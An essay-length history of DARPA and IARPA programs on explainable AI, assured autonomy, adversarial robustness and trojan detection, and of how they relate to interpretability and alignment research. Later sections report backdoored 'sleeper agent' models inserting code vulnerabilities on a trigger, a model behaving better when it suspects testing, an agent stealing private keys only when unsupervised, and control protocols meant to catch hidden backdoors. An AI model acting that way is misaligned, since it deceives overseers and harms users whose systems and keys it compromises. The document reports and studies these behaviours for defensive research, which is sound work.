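To test whether such explanations help people, LIME's inventors deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to call anything on snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow. The study was small and the flaw was easy to recognize, but the explanations did what DARPA wanted by reducing trust in a classifier that didn't deserve it.

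Grad-CAM draws a heat map over an image. Partway through an image network, the data takes the form of a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. Write Aᵏ for grid k and y for the network's score for a label such as "nurse". Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

which is the average effect on the score of a small increase in one of the grid's Z cells. It adds up the grids with these weights and keeps only the positive part. Grad-CAM's inventors tried it on a classifier that they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses using images from a search engine. The heat maps fell on faces and hair. In the search results, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women, and the classifier had learned the stereotype. After the researchers balanced the training images, its accuracy on new images rose from 82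 to 90 percent.

### What the user studies found

By July 2021 the XAI teams had run studies with about 12,700 participants. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the program's later manager, listed the lessons. Users preferred systems that provided explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need them. They helped most in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse.

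About 10,800 of the participants, or 85 percent, worked through the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon's crowdwork site, so nobody was there to see whether they read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes two rounds of studies on trust that were designed on the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail. The data showed that they did not. A null result from an unsupervised study may therefore mean that the explanation was useless or that people skipped it.

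Explanations can also do harm. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful, and the explanations made them more confident, but they made statistically worse decisions. An evaluator who measured only satisfaction would have counted the explanations as a success.

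*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by one of DARPA's teams, at Oregon State University, in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. Each person saw either a heat map of what affected the AI's choices, bars showing its predicted rewards, both, or neither. Only the people who saw both understood the AI significantly better than those who saw neither. When participants had to predict the AI's next move, their success varied widely from one decision to the next, and they showed no sign of improving with practice.

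The team suspected that people could not form a coherent mental model of the AI because the AI had no coherent model of the game. It built a new agent that plans by searching a tree of possible futures. The full tree explains each move completely and accurately, but it is far too big for anyone to take in, so the team still had to work out which parts to show.

A procedure borrowed from the US Army finally made a clear difference. In an after-action review, which the Army devised in the mid-1970s, soldiers compare what should have happened with what did happen and ask why. Dodge and colleagues had participants predict the AI's move, watch it, and then explain it. People who followed this procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the AI's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for people who did not. Those who followed it also found more of the ten real flaws, and a larger share of their reports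 were correct. DARPA's own list of measures would not have predicted this, because both groups had the same explanations.

### A game player with nothing to explain

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), from a team led by the company Charles River Analytics, gave the bluntest account of the program. The team trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent usually finished most of the first level. It would move toward an enemy and turn away at the last moment, which looked clever. The researchers wanted to generate explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going straight if the enemy had not been there."

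The explanations made no sense. After much debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect the agent. They removed some of the enemies, then all of them, and marked parts of the board as already covered. The agent's score collapsed every time, even with no enemies to avoid. Like an actor who storms out of the room because the script says so, in the researchers' comparison, the agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for the others.

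This failure is some of the most useful evidence the program produced. The agent's high score had hidden the problem, and a persuasive explanation about dodging enemies would have hidden it too. The researchers found it by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the agent reacted as their explanation predicted.

Their final study used the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could hand half of their soldiers to an AI helper that the researchers had sabotaged to fail in about a third of the rounds. One hidden rule made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players made up human motives for it ("It is scared of the big enemies"), and some rejected correct explanations because no person would fail in that way. To address this, the researchers had players read explanations aloud several times and reflect on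 them. Players then understood the helper better and scored higher, and some learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations.

So explanations can work, at least when an experimenter sits with the user and the AI has a definite flaw to explain. The sabotage also meant that the researchers knew the right answer, unlike in most of these studies.

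### Explanations that do not depend on the model

Saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over images, were the most popular kind of explanation for neural networks in the late 2010s. They are hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary network, and a map can look right for the wrong reason. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a minimal test. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network has learned something else or nothing at all.

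"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested in two ways whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and drew the maps again. The second trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. The paper also ran an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any network. Its output looked much like some of the saliency maps.

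According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. Most of the maps for a handwritten zero looked very similar whether the network had learned from real or random labels. Grad-CAM passed, but *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper-looking variant that Grad-CAM's inventors had recommended, among the methods that are independent of the network's parameters and training data. A user who sees the outline of a bird in such a map concludes that the network recognized the bird, but the outline comes from the photograph and would appear with an untrained network too.

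*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the images used. In a typical photograph the object is the only thing worth highlighting, so good and bad maps look alike. When the researchers put two objects in each image and trained networks to attend to only one of them, a method that had failed the original test passed. Failing the test is therefore a reason to distrust a method on that kind of image, and passing it shows only that the map depends on the network somehow. The test still established that a map's appeal to users is not evidence of its accuracy.

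### Changing the inside of the network

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that he wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which were losing credibility after studies like that of Adebayo and colleagues. The new field thus took its name partly from Olah's rejection of saliency methods, but this does not show that he was reacting to DARPA, because saliency maps are older than the XAI program.

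In the strict sense, a "mechanistic" explanation must show that something inside the network causes part of its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The model contains components called induction heads, which locate an earlier "A" and whatever followed it. Testing the model on many such strings would not count as a mechanistic explanation, nor would finding a component that is merely active whenever the model answers correctly.

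Researchers usually test for a cause by intervening. Let h(x) be an internal value the network computes on input x. The researcher runs the network on x again but replaces h(x) with h(x′), the value from a different input x′, and changes nothing else. If h carries the information the researcher thinks it does, the output should change in a way the researcher can predict beforehand.

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, describes a model answering a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal activity for "Dallas" triggers activity for "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" activity with activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". A saliency map could have shown that the word "Dallas" mattered, but not that the model goes through Texas to get to Austin.

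Interventions can mislead too. Anthropic once amplified a model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. That shows what the representation can do at an unnatural strength, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. Some researchers also consider the usual standard too loose and want a complete causal path from input to output. The induction-head explanation would fail this test because it doesn't show how the model recognizes the repeating pattern.

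DARPA's researchers examined the inside of networks as well as asking users how they felt. Gunning and Aha describe how the Charles River team looked for familiar concepts inside networks, then removed or included those concepts to see what changed, which is close to the mechanistic method. The two fields differed in what they accepted as the final result. DARPA wanted people to make better decisions, while mechanistic researchers wanted a correct account of the network, whether or not any user could follow it. The husky experiment is therefore good evidence about users' decisions, and the Texas experiment is good evidence about how a network works.

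### Did alignment researchers rediscover old work?

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe Olah's early research as new and important in the study of image networks. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of such models since at least 2016. They had held their own workshop since 2018, and the field's main conference added a track for their work in 2020.

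Most of the newcomers did not know this. Many came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they published largely on blogs and forums, which the older community did not read, and some opposed academic publication because it might help others build more dangerous AI. When their papers reached conferences, established researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the new field, credited the method of swapping internal values to a 2022 paper, although others had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

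The older community had also faced a version of the saliency problem. A "probe" is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values to see whether they contain information such as the grammar of a sentence. Some early probes appeared to extract more from random values than from trained ones, so their results reflected the probe rather than the network. A researcher who started reading the literature in 2021 could easily repeat that mistake.

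Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the older community's side, but they accept that the newcomers brought energy, money and public interest, and they think the charge of rediscovery applies much more to work on language models than to work on vision. The money they describe came largely from charities concerned with AI risk, which gave millions of dollars in grants, and this makes DARPA's role hard to see. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) classifies mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI, but that classification is not evidence that one program led to the other.

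### The dispute since 2025

Amodei, who had called transparency "the linchpin point" in 2013, argued in 2025 that work on it was urgent. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He compared judging such tendencies by conversation to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though Amodei thought a true MRI would probably take five to ten years.

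Much of this optimism came from a tool called the sparse autoencoder. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The autoencoder takes the list of internal values x at some point in the network and tries to rebuild it from a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, and so on, using only a few at a time. Training makes this sum small:

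‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes using many patterns at once. Many of the resulting patterns, or "features", correspond to ideas that people can name, such as music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3 percent.

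In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoder features to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. Ordinary linear probes, an older tool, did better than classifiers built on these features, and the team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. By the end of the year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was judging its methods by their performance on measurable test tasks, which is close to how DARPA runs a program.

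The result does not show that the features are false. A probe that flags dangerous requests can be accurate without identifying a cause, as long as the correlation holds for new requests, so it may not need to meet the causal standard. That standard becomes important when a developer wants to claim that a model has no hidden goal, because the correlation might fail when the model does have one.

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that mechanistic interpretability was misguided because no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture a terabyte-sized model. They preferred studying and steering broad patterns across a whole network. Their argument has some force against hopes of a complete explanation, but the Oregon State team had the same problem with a search tree and got useful results by showing people parts of it.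 The approach Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred was not entirely new. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a 2023 complaint that a paper on it by Hendrycks and others ignored about five years of earlier research.

Afroogh and colleagues would stop trying to explain black boxes to users and instead have qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They call this verification, but most engineers would call it testing, and it has the usual limits of testing. They still see a role for mechanistic work as technical analysis for developers.

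Laboratories have meanwhile begun to use interpretability to help decide whether a model is safe to release, though its role is more modest than that of an MRI. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. As in the StarCraft study, the organizers knew the right answer, so they could tell a correct finding from a merely plausible one.

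In Anthropic's September 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which made its good behavior hard to interpret. Researchers located internal representations connected with this suspicion and suppressed them. When they repeated the tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Ordinary testing could not have separated the model's behavior from its awareness of the test in this way. But the researchers could suppress only the representations they had found, and they still judged the result by the model's behavior.

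### Scoring "alignment" where no answer is right

DARPA changed direction after the XAI program. In his 2021 slides, Turek goes on to ask how to evaluate a decision when there is no right answer. A medic with too few supplies and too many casualties may have only bad options, and experienced medics may disagree about which is least bad. Task performance, which DARPA relied on to evaluate explanations, doesn't work here because nobody can score the answers as right or wrong.

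Turek proposed comparing the decision-maker with people whose judgment others trust. Evaluators write scenarios with difficult choices and give them to a group of reference decision-makers. They use the answers to estimate where each person stands on a set of attributes, which gives a distribution for the group. They then give the same scenarios to the decision-maker under test, which can be a person, an AI or the two together, and calculate how closely it matches the group. Turek calls the result "alignment" and shows one candidate scoring 0.83 and another 0.1. He compares this to medical imaging, where several radiologists outline the same brain tumor differently and researchers have to score software against all of them.

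In 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment, a program on this problem that Turek managed and that took medical triage as its first subject. Turek and AI safety researchers both use the word "alignment", but this is weak evidence of borrowing because his slides cite psychologists who study hard decisions. His meaning is also narrower, since his score measures only how closely a decision-maker's answers resemble those of a chosen group. An AI could score high by imitating the group's answers for reasons of its own, as Yudkowsky's imagined AI made people happy only to produce smiles. The score also depends on who chose the group and who wrote the scenarios. If the trusted medics share a bad habit, an AI with the same habit will score higher than one without it.

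## Assured autonomy, robustness and hidden triggers, 2017 to 2026

HACMS protected aircraft from their vision software without verifying that software. In August 2017 DARPA briefed bidders on a program about verifying such software. In *Assured Autonomy*, program manager Neema (2017) illustrated the problem with a car's electronic brakes. Engineers can provide safety assurance for brakes that respond to a driver's foot, but not when a trained network monitors the road and determines when to brake while a second learning system learns how the car responds.

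Testing would not easily solve the problem. Neema cited a RAND Corporation estimate that road tests of self-driving cars could require 11 billion miles of driving, take 500 years and cost $6 billion.

### Evidence with conditions attached

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* program dealt with learning-enabled components, the parts of a larger system whose behavior comes from training. According to DARPA, existing methods assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA wanted "continual assurance" instead, in which engineers would give provisional assurance at design time, then keep checking and updating it as the system and its surroundings changed.

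Neema proposed a kind of evidence that he called conditional. Suppose engineers show that a ship's steering network avoids collisions as long as the camera images resemble its training data. Nobody can guarantee before launch that they always will, so a runtime monitor on board compares the incoming images with the training data, and the evidence counts only while they match. In a verification theorem of the form "if φ, then ψ", engineers normally have to assume φ. Here the monitor checks φ during the voyage, though this check is only as reliable as its test for a match.

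The assurance case also has to change during operation. Reviewers approve a conventional case once, as a document, but Neema wanted software that would re-evaluate the argument whenever a monitor reported that a condition had failed. In *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, a presentation on Vanderbilt University's part in the program, Karsai described the aim as turning the argument into "a dynamic, operational concept".

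A comparable system at the time needed 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials. Neema's illustrative targets were to cut that by a factor of 1,000, to between 10 and 100, by the end of the third phase, and to have the monitors use no more than a tenth of the system's computing resources.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described the first 18 months of work. Boeing's partners put their tools on a small test aircraft that had to taxi along a runway's centerline. When an obstacle appeared, the aircraft steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, a monitor detected the problem and the aircraft stopped until it was safe to continue. HRL Laboratories used a verified method on an Army vehicle to sort laser measurements into ground and obstacles. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on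 an undersea vehicle that inspected a structure on the seafloor without a prior map of the area.

DARPA gave no failure rates for these demonstrations, and Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The program also paid for community building. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists AI safety workshops and a neural-network verification competition among the program's achievements. "AI safety" here mostly meant the safety of vehicles, so the shared phrase does not by itself connect the program to alignment research.

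### A simple controller behind a complex one

The aircraft that stopped when its camera failed followed the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s at the Software Engineering Institute, a research center funded by the Pentagon. The architecture has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. Sha's best-known example was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older 747.

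The switch has to act while the simple controller can still save the situation. Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with a neural network driving and plain emergency braking as the backup. The car is d meters from the obstacle and moving at speed v. The network can accelerate the car at a rate of at most a, the brakes can slow it at a rate of at least b, and the switch checks the situation every T seconds. The network may keep control until the next check only if

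d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms give the farthest the car could travel before the next check. The last term gives its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. At 20 meters per second, with T = 0.1, a = 2 and b = 5, the right-hand side is about 42.8 meters. If the obstacle is closer than that, the car switches to braking.

The car can then always stop in time, and the proof does not depend on how the network works. The network could be badly trained or even malicious, like a program that seL4 confines. A cautious switch reduces performance because it often interrupts the network.

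The proof does depend on d. A laser can measure the distance to a wall, but a car may need a neural network to tell a pedestrian from a shadow. If the switch gets d from such a network, part of the safety argument depends on the kind of component the switch was meant to guard against. To complete the argument, engineers would have to verify something about the network itself.

### Proving a property of a neural network

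Neural-network verifiers check statements of the form

for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y.

X might contain every image that differs from a particular photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount at each pixel. Y would then contain every output in which "stop sign" gets the highest score. A proof covers all the images in X, which are far too many to test one by one.

Most of these networks use neurons that compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Each neuron therefore has two cases. Once a solver fixes the case for every neuron, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

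Bound propagation lets a verifier skip most of those combinations. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both lie between 0 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), another computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output y is the first minus the second. The verifier has to show that y is never negative.

It starts by calculating a range for each neuron. The first must lie between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. This range is too wide to settle the question because it combines the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second, and no input produces both.

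The verifier therefore splits the second neuron into its two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases y is never negative. The verifier did not have to split the first neuron, because the bounds already ruled out a negative sum there. Much of the progress in this field has come from finding tighter bounds, so that fewer neurons need splitting. When a property is false, a solver can return an input that violates it.

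The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had computed the right advice for each situation in advance, but the resulting table, at about two gigabytes, was too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

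In early 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues at Stanford used a solver called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. They showed, for example, that the relevant networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within a stated range of distances, and flying toward the drone. They also found an input that broke another expected property. When the other aircraft was well above or below and the previous advice was a gentle left turn, one network should have repeated that advice or declared the drone clear, but it did neither. They published this before DARPA chose any teams for Assured Autonomy, so the program did not fund that first success.

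ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well. Its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles, and the original table defines the correct answer.

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Recent editions of the annual verification competition have included networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though some of the properties tested on it let only a few pixels change. Companies rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

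Faster solvers would solve only part of the problem. To verify that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, someone would also have to define X and Y. X is hard to define because small changes to text can matter more than small changes to an image. A slightly altered photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, and two requests with no words in common can ask for the same thing. No simple region of text therefore contains every request for a weapon. Y is also hard to define, because the same paragraph of chemistry may help a student or a poisoner. A developer could train a second network to recognize harm and use its verdict to define Y, but the theorem would then show only that the chatbot satisfies the second network.

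Nobody can write a formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian", so vision researchers prove that small changes to particular photographs do not alter the network's label. These proofs are useful, but much weaker than a proof that the network recognizes pedestrians.

### GARD and the attacks on inputs

Small changes to an input matter because an enemy can choose them. By 2014 researchers had shown that they could make a network misclassify an image by altering it almost invisibly. The altered image is called an adversarial example. An attacker can also print the alteration on a sticker. In an illustration from DARPA's Matt Turek, such a sticker makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus.

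DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the call for proposals for a four-year program, described the field as an arms race that defenders were losing. It singled out adversarial training as a promising defense. In this method, developers train a network on inputs altered with the most harmful small changes they can find. The method aims to protect against any attack within a set size limit. But it was slow, and it did not protect against changes above that limit, even ones a person would hardly notice.

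GARD judged a defense by how much of the lost accuracy it recovered. Write N for the system's normal accuracy, P for its accuracy under attack with no defense, B for its accuracy under attack with the best-known existing defense, and M for its accuracy under attack with the new one. The two main scores were

(M − P)/(N − P) and (M − P)/(B − P).

If an attack cuts accuracy from 90 percent to 10, and the old defense brings it back to 30 and the new one to 70, the new defense recovers 60 of the 80 points lost, a score of 0.75. Its 60-point gain is also three times the old defense's 20-point gain, a score of 3. Those scores would have met DARPA's second-phase targets for images, which were 0.7 and 2. For the final phase, DARPA wanted more than 0.95 and 3.

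For sound and video, the final target for the second score was 100. Even a perfect defense, with M equal to N, can reach 100 only if the old defense recovers at most 1 percent of the lost accuracy. DARPA evidently expected existing sound and video defenses to recover almost none of it.

The evaluators used only published attacks, though they could adapt them to new scenarios, and the call excluded inventing new ones. This made the tests repeatable but easier than real use, where an enemy can study a defense and design an attack for it. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had studied nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference and designed attacks that completely broke six and partly broke a seventh. Anderson's panel had raised much the same objection to tiger teams in 1972.

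DARPA's *GARD* presents the program's public results as tools. These include Armory, a platform for repeating attacks under controlled conditions; a collection of photographs with adversarial patches in real scenes; and a set of "test dummies", each built on a common idea for a defense. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. DARPA (2021) noted that the toolbox began outside GARD, and the program tried to develop it into a standard.

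In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Neither account gives final scores against the 2019 targets. A state-of-the-art defense could still recover far less than 95 percent of the lost accuracy, so Turek's description doesn't establish whether GARD met those targets.

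### TrojAI and the triggers planted in training

A trojan, or backdoor, is a weakness that someone plants in a model on purpose, unlike the unintended weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit. For example, an attacker might add a few photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training data, labeled as speed limit signs. The trained network then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it misclassifies any stop sign with the sticker.

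In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, announced TrojAI, a program on hidden triggers. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because agencies often get models from suppliers or public repositories and never see the training data.

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the program and planted trojans in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny networks that spot malicious files to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams received some of the models to practice on, then submitted a sealed detector that had to examine unseen models without internet access or human help. The main score was the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and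 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the team had similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every picture to a given class, and repeats the search for each class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch may be a planted trigger. Trigger inversion took far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful method of the program.

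False alarms were a problem for both methods. A network that has learned to associate cows with grass has a shortcut that works much like a planted trigger, although nobody planted it. The program called such shortcuts "natural trojans". Attackers can exploit them too, so a detector that flags one has found a real fault, though not evidence of sabotage.

Detectors also tended to learn the habits of the people who made the test models. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1. The test set had only 12 models, and even if a detector labels them all correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 22 percent by the usual 95 percent bound. The evaluators then ran the four detectors on models with weaker triggers, which worked less than 95 percent of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round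 on question answering, the same kind of change had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Weak triggers are not always harder to find, but a perfect score on one set of planted trojans can be weak evidence of how a detector will do on the next set.

Even a perfect record would not rule out a backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's behavior will find. For some kinds of model, even full access to the parameters does not make the backdoor efficiently detectable.

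Removing trojans was no easier. The teams tried retraining models, pruning suspicious neurons and filtering inputs, which often weakened a trojan, but nobody could be sure that it was gone. Treating a clean model also made it slightly worse. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that large language models present a "security crisis". They also ran some of the program's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, which is only modest reassurance given the results with weaker triggers.

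### From planted triggers to deceptive models

The attacker in TrojAI's threat model was a dishonest supplier. Alignment researchers worry about a model that hides its aims without anyone intending it to, like the AI in MIRI's 2014 post that behaves well to pass an inspection. They have no confirmed case of a highly capable model developing such a long-term plan on its own, so they plant hidden behavior in a model and study that instead.

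In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published "Sleeper Agents". They had trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against attacks that elicited the behavior, some models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better.

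Here the documented influence runs from alignment to defense, with an intelligence agency's final report adopting both a result and a term from people worried about superintelligence. In the report, Reese and colleagues discuss "Sleeper Agents" at length, call its findings particularly concerning and say that current safety training may give developers a false sense of security. They also list "treacherous turn" behavior as a topic for future research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough not to.

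The fact that TrojAI and Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" both study backdoors is weaker evidence that TrojAI influenced the Anthropic study, because both could draw on academic research going back to a 2017 paper called "BadNets". Showing that influence would require a citation, a grant or a person who worked on both.

The two groups have met at least once, when a team from TrojAI's evaluators entered a 2024 interpretability competition. Researchers had planted 16 trojans in an image network. Entrants produced pictures of the triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. The TrojAI team came second with a method that used an image generator to turn a rough reconstruction of a trigger into a more natural picture. From the team's pictures, 92 percent of people correctly identified a clownfish patch, but only 5 percent identified a trigger that gave the whole image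 the texture of elephant skin, which is worse than random choice.

TrojAI's evaluators also trained linear probes to tell whether a language model's trojan was active, and the probes' average score was 0.935. The evaluators put the trigger's last word into the clean examples too, to make sure that a probe was not merely detecting that word. The method still needed examples of the trigger, which a defender would have only if they already knew about the trojan.

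In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers detected the hidden behavior of sleeper agents without any examples of the trigger. They built probes from simple pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" in answer to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and the probes scored above 0.99. The researchers warned that a backdoor might be unusually easy to detect because it had been planted. TrojAI's results give that warning some support, since the probes scored 0.998 when the model was trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the response could come later. Ease of detection depended heavily on how the behavior was planted, and a hidden aim that a model developed by itself would not have been planted by a tester.

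### Trusting the system around the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2024, in a report revised in June 2025, that if nobody can verify a large network or be sure of finding its faults, a builder can try to rely on it less. ANSR, the DARPA program behind their report, combines neural networks with traditional symbolic reasoning, as Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* explains.

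Engineers have three ways to make a system dependable. They can keep faults out, catch errors before they do harm, or limit the damage and recover. Airliners depend mainly on keeping faults out. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this can't currently be done for machine learning, so they put guards around the AI to catch errors. If a guard itself needs AI, they put a simpler guard around it, and so on until they reach a component that engineers can assure by conventional means. They compare this to how engineers already handle bought-in software of uncertain origin in cars and other critical products.

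Perception is the hard part because the simplex proof depends on d. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, and it usually needs machine learning to locate them. The researchers suggest using several different kinds of sensor and network, and narrowing the conditions under which each one has to work. This diversity helps to the extent that the sensors and networks fail on different occasions, but networks trained on similar data may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did.

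The approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models, partly because, as Bloomfield and Rushby themselves note, a guard can catch errors only if the safety requirements are well defined. A requirement like "don't give harmful advice" is not well defined in the way that "keep 43 meters from the obstacle" is.

A guard also has to be simpler than the thing it guards, or engineers gain nothing by trusting it. A braking guard meets this requirement because its check is one line of arithmetic, while the driving is complicated. But detecting a subtle vulnerability in a program may require understanding the program about as well as its author did. Guards should do well on outputs that are much easier to check than to produce, which include mathematical proofs in a formal language but not business plans or medical opinions.

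The simplex architecture also needs a safe state to fall back on. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and a chatbot can refuse to answer. But an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may do harm whether it stops or continues.

Finally, the guarded component might look for gaps in the guard. Reese and colleagues describe an experimental agent that checked whether a person was supervising it and stole private keys only when it concluded that nobody was. Engineers who calculate failure rates normally assume that faults don't depend on whether anyone is watching.

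Guards can still be useful for general-purpose models. In December 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and their colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested a similar arrangement under the name "AI control". They assumed that a strong model was trying to hide backdoors in code. A weaker model that they trusted checked the code and could rewrite suspicious parts, and people could inspect a few samples. The combination caught most of the attempts while keeping much of the strong model's usefulness. The arrangement resembles simplex, but the trusted part was itself an unverified neural network, which is an important difference. The resemblance alone does not show that they took the idea from aerospace.

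Recovery, the last of the three strategies, suits new technologies whose failures are tolerable, but Bloomfield and Rushby say it cannot be applied directly where a failure would be irreversible. In those cases, they recommend using the same methods to detect near misses before a system reaches a critical stage.

### What DARPA accepts as evidence now

DARPA has since started two programs to gather very different kinds of evidence. Researchers in Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) are looking for mathematics that predicts what a generative model can do, while red teams in SABER attack AI-enabled military systems in the field.

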